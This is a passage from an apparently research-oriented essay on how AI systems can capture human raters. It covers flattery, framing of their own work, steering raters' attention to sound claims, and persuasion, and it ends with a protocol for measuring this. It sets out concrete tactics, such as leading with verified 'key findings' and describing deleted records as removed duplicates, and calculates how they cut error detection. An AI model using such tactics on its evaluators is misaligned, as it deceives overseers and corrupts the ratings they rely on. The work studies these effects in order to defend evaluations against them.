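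Cheng and colleagues did measure something close to decisions, and they found harm, as people whose chatbot had taken their side were less willing to apologise. But they compared that chatbot with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with no advice. Sycophantic advice could be better than no advice but worse than frank advice. The topics also differ, and people may find it easier to change their minds about a tax estimate than about whether they wronged a friend.

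Conlon and Schwardmann found, as a secondary result, that the more sycophantic chatbot increased people's certainty more than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. This should worry an evaluator more than the main result reassures them, because a rater's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy if the system being evaluated can raise it this way.

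### Checking ratings against what students learned

Universities face a similar problem when students rate their lecturers, though exams give some idea of what the lecturers taught them. In the best-known example, a 1973 hoax, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor to lecture as "Dr Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. As Knight (1977) recounts in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the lecture was warm, funny and complete nonsense. Three audiences gave it more favourable responses than unfavourable ones, and nobody detected the hoax.

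The hoax proved less than its fame suggests, because Naftulin and colleagues measured satisfaction but didn't test the audience or ask people how much they had learned. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new groups of students and asked them whether they had learned from it. The students again rated the lecture highly and said they had enjoyed it, but they didn't believe they had learned from it.

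A controlled version gives a better idea of how charm affects ratings. In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware and Williams (1974) filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. He gave versions with 26, 14 and 4 teaching points, each once expressively, with humour and enthusiasm, and once flatly. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

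| Delivery | Teaching points | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

The expressive lecturer deserved some of his higher ratings, since his students did better on the test at every level of content. In the most striking comparison, students rated the expressive lecture with 4 content points about as highly as the flat one with 26. This is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems, because the two groups also got the same average test score.

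In the expressive lectures, cutting the content from 26 points to 4 lowered the test score from 12.5 to 9.5, but the rating fell by only about 4 points, which was not significant. The same cut lowered the flat lecturer's rating by about 14 points. Charm had weakened the students' ability to tell better work from worse. That is a more serious problem than a uniform bonus for charm, because an evaluator can't fix it by subtracting a constant from every charming system's score.

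A test straight after a lecture may also miss what matters. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to core classes at random, with some balancing by sex and athletic recruitment. Everyone teaching a course uses the same syllabus and exams, and the mathematics lecturers divide the marking by question, so a lenient lecturer can't raise their own class's grades. Carrell and West could compare how each calculus lecturer's students did in calculus and in later courses that built on it.

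Lecturers whose students did well in calculus tended to get better ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but the correlation between ratings and students' results in later courses was −0.31. The lecturer who ranked last on later results ranked sixth on student ratings. A lecturer one standard deviation better than average raised grades by only about 5% of a standard deviation, so a ranking like this is bound to be noisy.

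Carrell and West, who did not measure charm, suspect that some lecturers kept closely to the exam material while others taught a broader understanding that helped students later. If so, the students may have judged correctly what they could see at the time. Many raters of AI systems are in the same position. Someone who tries a program for ten minutes can tell whether it runs, but not whether another programmer could maintain it next year.

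### Do jurors favour lawyers they like?

The evidence that likeable lawyers win more cases is limited. Diamond, Casper and colleagues (1996), in *Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial*, found little research on how jurors react to lawyers, and much of it used students in place of jurors.

Wood, Sicafuse and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict*, surveyed 572 real jurors about the lawyers in their trials. According to National Law Review's *Study Shows Juror Perceptions of Courtroom Attorneys Affect Verdicts* (2018), jurors' ratings of a lawyer's sincerity and demeanour did not predict the verdict, but their ratings of preparedness and presentation of evidence did. The survey can't establish the cause, because a lawyer with a strong case will find it easier to look prepared, and jurors who have sided with a lawyer may remember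 the performance more kindly. Wood and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which aggressive defence lawyers won more often than passive ones, so a lawyer's manner may affect verdicts for reasons that have little to do with being liked.

In an experiment on expert witnesses, Brodsky (2009) had 210 psychology students act as jurors. The students found likeable experts more trustworthy, but not more knowledgeable or confident, and likeability did not significantly change the sentences they chose.

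Liking a speaker may affect what people think of the speaker more than it affects a specific decision based on evidence. If that holds for AI systems, asking raters "How good was this assistant?" will be riskier than asking "Does this program pass the test?" But the effects in court may be weak partly because courts keep lawyers from talking privately with jurors, whereas a rater may chat with the system for an hour.

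### Signs that an evaluation has this problem

Several patterns in an evaluation's own data should make its organisers suspicious:

- Ratings drop when the system corrects a rater, including when a gold label shows that the correction was right.
- Some systems' ratings hardly fall when their work gets worse, as happened with the expressive lecturer. This is easy to miss if the evaluator looks only at average scores.
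- Scores for separate qualities rise and fall together without a reason in the work. If raters find a friendly system more accurate and better at arithmetic, and the answer key disagrees, a halo is the likely explanation.
- Raters explain their scores by saying that the system understood them or was easy to talk to, and can't point to anything in the work.
- Raters who talked with the system score its work higher than people who saw only the work.
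- Raters become more confident without becoming more accurate.
- Ordinary users are enthusiastic while experts are uneasy, as they were before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

None of these proves capture. Users may value something that experts overlook, and a rater who talked with the system may have learned something relevant about its work. An evaluation can also have the problem and show little sign of it. If two models get equal ratings although one flatters more, both may already be as agreeable as raters want. Naveed and Fain would have found no significant effect on ratings if they had compared only the baseline with the sycophantic personas. They found a gap because they also included a version of the same model that was willing to disagree.

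## How framing and attention change what raters notice

Even a rater who has no feelings about a system can misjudge its work because of how the system describes it. Suppose an AI agent tidies a customer database and 300 records disappear. If the agent reports that it removed duplicates, a rater will expect fewer records and move on. If it reports that it deleted 300 records it couldn't match, the same rater will want to know who those customers were, even though the database is identical in both cases.

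### How jurors turn evidence into a story

The best-known account of this process is the story model of jury decisions, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed in the 1980s. *Jury Decision-Making* (Troop, 2023) describes it as the most popular psychological theory of how jurors decide. According to *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996), jurors turn jumbled and incomplete evidence into a narrative about who did what and why, filling the gaps from their own experience. They then choose the verdict that best fits the narrative, rather than keeping a running total of the evidence for and against guilt.

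Jurors prefer a story that accounts for most of the evidence and is coherent. A coherent story doesn't contradict itself, matches what jurors know of the world, and has no important part missing, such as a motive. Jurors are more confident when only one story meets these standards, but a false story can meet them all. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors swayed by a consistent and plausible story give too little weight to the credibility of its sources.

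The Simpson murder trial of 1995 shows how a story can make evidence seem irrelevant. Prosecutors presented Simpson's violence towards his former wife as part of the motive, but several jurors saw no connection. One told a newspaper, "This was a murder trial, not domestic abuse." Hastie and Pennington interpreted the jurors' remarks after the verdict, so the case illustrates their model without testing it.

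OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes an experiment in which people read 119 statements based on a real killing, gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. Those who voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also "remembered" statements that fitted this story but that they had never read. People who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. A rater who accepts an agent's account of its work might likewise recall a test that the agent never ran.

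### The same evidence in a different order

The memory test can't show that stories cause verdicts, because people may adjust their memories to suit a verdict they have already reached. Pennington and Hastie therefore ran another experiment, in which they made one side's story easier to build than the other's. As Hastie (1999) explains in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, they presented evidence either in story order, which followed the events as they had happened, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the original trial. OnFiction gives the highest and lowest conviction rates:

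| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The evidence was the same, so its order accounts for the 47-point difference between the two most lopsided arrangements. One side would probably gain less by reorganising only its own evidence. People were most confident in their verdicts when they had heard the evidence in story order.

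Telling jurors the story in advance may also influence their verdict. Hastie mentions an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40% after one that introduced the defence's. An AI system's summary at the top of its work is similar to an opening statement, but the rater usually doesn't get another from an opposing side.

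Psychologists have also found order effects outside the story model. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) cites a study in which doctors' diagnoses depended on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first. Which position has the most influence is less clear. A different Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, found that mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest incriminating testimony came first, although earlier researchers had claimed that the latest evidence has the most influence in court.

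Evaluators shouldn't respond by scrambling the material, because a clear narrative helps people understand a complicated case. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) describes research in which mock jurors' decisions fit the evidence better when it was presented chronologically than when it was arranged by legal issue. The risk comes from hearing only one narrative, from a party with an interest in the outcome.

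Some people are more exposed to this risk than others. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes a range from jurors who select evidence to build a single story and don't acknowledge anything that conflicts with it, to jurors who build several stories and compare each with the evidence. The jurors with a single story were very certain and chose more extreme verdicts. Lempert (1991), in *Telling Tales in Court*, suggests that the process reinforces itself, because jurors give extra weight to evidence that fits the story they prefer and discount the rest. A very certain rater may never have considered an alternative to the system's account.

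### Rating a model by its description

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) applied framing to AI models directly. In the experiment, 162 people each worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each person saw a page describing a model from the same family, including its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read about the model they were about to use, a third about a weaker model, and a third about a stronger one, so that someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

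Participants first rated how useful and easy to use they expected the model to be, on a five-point scale, and how intelligent, on a seven-point scale.

| Description | Expected usefulness and ease | Expected intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms, spending at least five minutes on each task. Afterwards, people who had read the flattering description lowered their ratings and people who had read the unflattering one raised theirs, which narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it.

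After three tasks, the people given a flattering description of their model gave higher ratings than those given an unflattering one, even though the flattering-description group generally had worse models. Because of the study's design, 36 of the 54 people in that group had the weakest model in its family, while 36 of the 54 in the other group had the strongest.

Each step up in the real model's tier raised the quality of people's work by 0.44 standard deviations, while the description of the model had no significant effect. But the quality of a person's work didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. Their opinion improved when the model met or exceeded their expectations and when they became more confident in working with it.

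Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings measure how well expectations were managed at least as much as they measure the model itself, which goes further than their data support. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30, roughly the same as the correlation between human raters). With such a noisy measure, the study could easily have missed a real link between quality and opinion. It is also unsurprising that people who say a model exceeded their expectations then rate it more highly.

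The description came from the researchers, not the model, so this isn't rater capture. An evaluator who tells raters that they are testing the new flagship model could produce the same effect. A system could also try to set expectations by saying it has checked everything carefully, though this experiment doesn't show whether people would believe it. Boasting isn't always the best strategy, since people were pleased when a model did better than they had expected.

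The descriptions also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, participants given a flattering description of the model submitted text about twice as similar to the model's wording as participants given an unflattering one. Those given the flattering description may have thought that a better model's suggestions needed less of their own input.

### Twenty claims and five checks

Framing changes how raters interpret what they see, and attention capture changes which parts they examine. Suppose an AI system writes a report with 20 factual claims, one of which is false. A rater has ten minutes, enough to check five claims, and will always recognise the false one if they check it.

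If the rater picks five claims at random, the chance of catching the error is 5/20, or 25%. Now suppose the system begins with a summary of its five "key findings", all of them true. A rater who checks these five has no chance of catching the error. Many raters would do something in between. If there are *N* claims and the rater can check *k*, but spends *m* of those checks on sound claims that the system has highlighted and picks the rest at random from the other claims, then:

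$$P(\text{catching the error}) = \frac{k - m}{N - m}$$

If a rater uses three checks on the highlighted claims, the chance of finding the error is 2/17, or about 12%. So even a rater who only partly follows the summary loses about half of an already small chance.

The steered checks also provide no evidence about whether the report contains an error. Suppose half of all such reports contain one false claim and the others contain none. A rater who checks five random claims and finds them all true can lower the probability of an error from 50% to 43%. If the system instead chose five claims it knew were true, the probability stays at 50%, because those checks would have succeeded whether or not the report contained an error. The second rater may still feel as reassured as the first.

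A summary can also help raters. If the system highlights the five claims it is least sure of and the false one is among them, the rater will find it. Removing all summaries would protect raters from a misleading system but would also deprive them of an honest system's help.

Even without any steering, the rater in this example misses the error 75% of the time because of overload. The system's summary can add at most 25 percentage points to that rate. A high rate of missed errors is therefore not enough to show attention capture. To show it, researchers have to change how the system presents its work while keeping the work and the rater's time the same.

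### Defects that nobody pointed away from

By that standard, the most detailed recent study of missed errors shows only that people miss them unaided. In October 2026, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and on the last two it had a silent defect that they missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

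The recordings covered 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of the defects and missed or failed to fix the other 43. In 34 of these 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
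| Tested something relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest drop was between checking the code at all and checking for the actual defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

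Raters can therefore miss more errors than the 20-claim example suggests, because checking the right place isn't always enough. In five attempts, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

Participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all attempts, their eyes paused less often when they fixed the defect (147 times per minute) than when they didn't (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and not the other, there were about seven more pauses per minute on the task where they succeeded. Gaze was therefore not a reliable sign of careful checking. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the rest, although part of the difference may be the time the repair itself took.

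One result suggests that an agent's recent record affects how closely people check its work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, raters may check less carefully after a single good answer.

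The researchers had planted the defects, and they did not test whether the agent's messages drew people's attention away from them. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is closer to a case of steering attention, but the programs themselves had changed along with their presentation.

### When raters see the model's own answers

A system can also direct a rater's attention by suggesting an answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether people and a model could do better together than either alone. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

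Accuracy rose from 28.4% for people without help to 38.3% for people who saw the suggestions, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, which was not statistically significant. The suggestions may have helped a little when the model was wrong, but they didn't reliably help people catch its mistakes, which is when an evaluator needs raters most.

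Xu and colleagues looked through individual answers and found that people tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. This suggests that order matters here too, but a test would have to swap the two suggestions to separate the effects of position and content. Some people also used a suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions.

The researchers also tried having the model divide each question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and pass the rest to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but not at all on the three sets of deception questions, where people had to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The model's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and not about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

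In this study, the system chose what people looked at and led them away from the question that mattered. Nothing suggests that it meant to, and accuracy on these questions did not change, so the study doesn't show that steering made judgements worse. It does show a weakness in the common practice of saving raters' time by sending them only the parts that the model is unsure about. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

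People don't always follow a machine's suggestion. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on software that predicts whether defendants and offenders will reoffend or miss a court date. The review found that the software has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override it. But judges have long experience of similar cases and may have information about the defendant that the software lacks, so they have much more reason to disagree with a machine than a crowdworker facing an unfamiliar question does.

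### Vivid evidence

Gruesome photographs raise a similar concern in court because they may hold jurors' attention on one part of a case. A photograph of a victim's wounds can show how the person died without helping to identify the killer. If nobody disputes the cause of death, but jurors who see the photograph convict more often than jurors who only hear it described, the photograph has influenced them beyond what it proves.

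Hastie and Pennington begin their essay on the Simpson trial by stating that vivid events affect the mind more than tightly constructed arguments. Their own experiments don't establish this. They acknowledge in *Implications of the Story Model* that they had not studied extremely violent crimes or other cases likely to provoke strong emotions, so we can't learn from the order experiment how much a shocking photograph would add.

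Such evidence doesn't guarantee a conviction. The jury in the Simpson trial saw horrifying photographs of the victims' bodies and acquitted after about three hours of discussion. One verdict can't show that the photographs had no influence, but it is what we would expect from the story model. The photographs fitted both sides' stories, because the defence could accept that the murders were brutal and still argue that someone else had committed them.

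A polished demonstration can draw a rater's attention away from what it doesn't show. If an agent builds a booking website and shows the rater an animated calendar, the demonstration is good evidence that the calendar works but no evidence that the site stores customers' card details safely. A rater who spends eight of their ten minutes on the calendar has little time left to check how the site stores those details.

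## How far a skilled advocate can move a verdict

A skilled advocate can build rapport, choose the framing and direct attention at once. To measure the combined effect, researchers have to change the advocate and keep the case the same. Court records rarely allow this comparison because lawyers and clients choose one another, so a lawyer who wins often may win because of stronger cases.

### One murder defendant in five

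Philadelphia was an exception. From April 1993, its courts sent every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. A clerk kept count in a log book, so apart from conflicts of interest, the details of a case had almost no bearing on whether it went to the Defender Association or a private lawyer. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared the outcomes of 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005.

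Many defendants changed lawyers afterwards. By an early hearing, only 59.2% of those assigned a public defender still had one, while 15.5% of those assigned a private lawyer had moved to a public defender. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment, and scaled up the difference to allow for the switching:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{outcome if assigned a public defender} - \text{outcome if assigned a private lawyer}}{0.592 - 0.155}$$

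For life sentences this gives (19.5 − 26.2)/0.437, or about −15 percentage points. The last column of the table shows their preferred estimates, which also adjust for defendants' age, criminal record and charges.

| Outcome | Assigned a private lawyer | Assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −3.7 points (not significant) |
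| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21.3 points |

Having a public defender reduced the risk of a life sentence by 62%. The evidence for the 19% fall in murder convictions is much weaker. Without the adjustments, the estimated fall is only 5 percentage points and not significant, and even the adjusted figure is no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

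When Anderson and Heaton ignored which lawyer each defendant was assigned and compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, as most earlier studies had, the estimated effect on life sentences shrank to 4.6 percentage points. An evaluator who lets raters choose which system to judge faces the same problem.

Much of the difference probably arose before trial. Public defenders worked in pairs with investigators, drew a salary and controlled some money for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers got a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. They earned nothing extra for preparing more thoroughly, and the lawyers and judges whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed said that appointed lawyers prepared less than public defenders did.

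Public defenders also spent more time with their clients, which made it easier to persuade some of them to accept a plea bargain. Clients who admitted a lesser charge could avoid a murder conviction and a life sentence. That would explain why sentences fell so much even though the share of defendants found guilty of any charge hardly changed.

Courtroom skill may have helped too. Guilty pleas rose but the overall conviction rate didn't, so public defenders must have lost a smaller share of their trials, either by arguing better or by choosing more wisely which cases to try. In 89 cases with two defendants, one represented by each kind of lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted of every charge, compared with 16 of their co-defendants. The two defendants in each case faced much of the same evidence but may have played different parts in the crime.

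So the 62% doesn't measure persuasion, since a lawyer who finds a new witness has improved the case itself. A narrower comparison, between lawyers in the same office, gives a smaller figure. Anderson and Heaton cite research by Abrams and Yoon on a public defender's office in Nevada that also assigned cases at random. Each extra year of a lawyer's experience was associated with a 1.7% shorter sentence, although experience presumably improves preparation as well as advocacy.

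### Experts who thought they were on a side

In real trials, experts tend to score the same offender in favour of whichever side hired them, even though a trained rater with a fixed scale ought to be harder to sway than a jury. Lawyers may simply pick experts who already favour their side.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. They misled some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence. All of them scored the offenders on two widely used risk-assessment scales. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores, and the largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. For that difference, if both groups' scores followed a normal distribution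 with the same spread, a typical expert on the prosecution's side would have scored the offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the other side.

That is the top of the range, and Murrie and colleagues conclude only that some experts show this allegiance. Those experts may be unaware of their bias. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers later sent participants their scores to show how they compared, and the experts still didn't recognise their own bias.

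This shift came from the experts' belief about whom they were working for, so it would count as rater capture only if the system under evaluation had created that belief. A developer's own staff may hold such a belief before they see any output. An AI agent that spends an afternoon treating a rater as a teammate might create a weaker version, but the experiment didn't test this. These experts had professional training and a structured scale, and their ratings still shifted, so those safeguards don't make raters immune.

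### AI systems against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI systems are. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked to either an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI system or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

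The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Across the first two experiments, AI systems moved people by 13.9 points relative to the control group, 6.0 points more than the debaters did. Some of the debaters returned with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still moved people by 4.1 points less than the AI did. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved people by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI.

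In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI system an extra 21.3 pence, a gap of 14.7 pence. Some accounts, such as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, give the gap as 10.8 pence because they use the June version of the paper, which Hackenburg and colleagues revised in November.

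### Thirty-seven claims or twelve

The AI systems wrote far more than people could, and almost instantly, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
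| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restriction eliminated the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters but left most of their influence in place, about 9.7 of the original 13.9 points. The researchers shortened the messages and slowed them down at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

They attribute this to longer messages holding more facts, or at least more statements that sound like facts. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These correlations between group averages can't prove that the claims persuaded people, but the restriction experiment also suggests that they did. Rapport seems to have mattered less. Human persuaders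 who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

People were also very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

To help explain their main result, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their partner after each conversation. These ratings may be the study's most useful numbers for an evaluator. Making an AI system write less and reply more slowly lowered its scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned by about 12 points out of 100 each. Scores for enjoyment and for making people feel understood fell by about half as much. The higher scores for longer messages were partly justified, since those messages contained more arguments. But they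 probably weren't fully justified, because people were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

A length limit also makes checking more practical. If one claim is false, a rater with time to check five at random has a 14% chance of finding it among 37 claims and a 42% chance among 12. But a correct answer may need a long explanation, and a system that has to cut words may drop the caveats first. A slower pace matters only in live conversation, because a rater who reads a finished report already controls the pace, within the time available.

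Asking a model to be brief isn't enough to enforce a limit. Some models in the experiment kept overshooting the requested length and others kept undershooting it, so the researchers reset the request every day. If *E* is the target length, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, the next request is:

$$\ell = \frac{E - pM}{1 - p}$$

If the target is 51 words and the average is 60 after 40% of the conversations, the model would next be asked for (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. This keeps the overall average on target, which is what an experiment needs. But a rater could still receive a single message of 300 words, so an evaluation would need a hard limit on each message.

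### Why persuasive AI hasn't visibly swung elections

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, accepts the laboratory findings that AI systems can beat champion debaters, but rates AI persuasion overall between the median person and the median professional. Linch is judging a broader ability that includes building relationships and influencing crowds, and doubts that experiments in which people give away part of a pound tell us much about larger donations. A follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), adds that, outside the lab, industries that depend on persuasion don't seem to have adopted AI any faster than other office work has.

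Tadepalli (2026) is even more sceptical in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT have also done badly. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them gained traction with a real audience. The UK AI Security Institute sees little evidence so far of malicious AI persuasion at scale.

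The election result is weak evidence, because many things move voters and seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking to an AI. The texting figure is more informative. If the 1.7% of contacted voters who replied had each moved by 13.9 points, the average across all the voters contacted would have moved by about 0.24 points, which is too little for a poll to detect. A large effect per conversation can therefore have no visible effect on an election.

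Tadepalli argues that people in experiments volunteer their attention, whereas voters and social media users don't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Linch describes an episode that fits this view, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts, some of which invented traumatic life stories, seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of human users. The experiment took place outside a laboratory, but the people it tried to persuade had asked for arguments.

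Paid raters also have to read the system's messages, because that is their job. The main reason to expect AI persuasion to fail in public life is that people can ignore it, and that doesn't protect an evaluation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading doesn't protect an evaluation either, because a rating usually goes into the data within minutes and stays there, even if the rater later changes their mind.

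Raters have other protection because they work on a defined task, usually have a rubric, and can sometimes check the evidence themselves. The forensic experts' scales show that a rubric alone may not be enough. Checkable evidence should help more, if raters have time to check the part that matters.

### From an opinion to a rating

Changing someone's opinion on a policy is different from changing their rating of a piece of work, and nothing in the experiment supports converting 13.9 points out of 100 into 0.56 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people know little about most policies, so new facts can reasonably change their minds, and there is no gold label for how much their opinions should change. But a rater who sees a program crash has a good reason to ignore whatever the system wrote about it. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed their models to persuade, using the strategy that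 had worked best in earlier research. A system under evaluation normally has no such instruction, though training on approval might push it toward persuasion.

Experiments in which a single AI system argues for an answer that the researchers know to be right or wrong come closer to a rater's job. For a rough idea of what is at stake before measuring anything, an evaluator can work out how much a shift of a given size would matter. Suppose each wrong output makes an impression on the rater, these impressions follow a normal distribution, and the rater approves any output whose impression is good enough. If raters approve 30% of wrong outputs under a neutral presentation, then a presentation that improves every impression by *s* standard deviations gives:

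$$\text{false approval rate} = \Phi(s - 0.52)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.52 is the value that makes the rate 30% when *s* is zero. A shift of 0.2, which social scientists conventionally call small, would raise the false approval rate to 37%. A shift of 0.5 would raise it to 49%, and a shift of 0.85, the largest difference between the forensic experts, would raise it to 63%. If the evaluator can tolerate a rate of at most 40%, a shift of about 0.27 would exceed that limit. This shift is roughly a third of the largest effect produced by the experts' belief about their employer.

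## Measuring capture in a human evaluation

An evaluator can measure capture by changing how a system behaves towards its raters while keeping its work the same. Suppose a railway company is testing an assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds. Raters read each answer, check what they have time to, and approve or reject it. The company wants to know whether the assistant's manner leads raters to approve wrong answers.

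### Setting up the comparisons

The company first mixes gold-labelled answers in with the ordinary ones. Staff who know the fare rules can set these labels without a time limit. The wrong answers should be mistakes the assistant actually makes, such as quoting the refund deadline for a different kind of ticket, because anyone can reject an absurd answer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the public voted on language models that AI agents had trained, and some comparisons included an off-topic answer as a check. Voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks in the first round. This shows that they were reading the answers, but not that they would have caught a plausible mistake.

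Raters who notice that half the answers are wrong will probably become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. The company can keep errors as rare as they normally are, but will then need many more ratings. If it can't afford them, it should at least give every group the same proportion of wrong answers.

Next, the company writes a plain and a friendly version of each of these answers, with the same facts in the same order and at a similar length, and randomly assigns the versions to raters. At least one version should be less agreeable than the assistant usually is, because Naveed and Fain found a gap in ratings only at the less agreeable end of the range.

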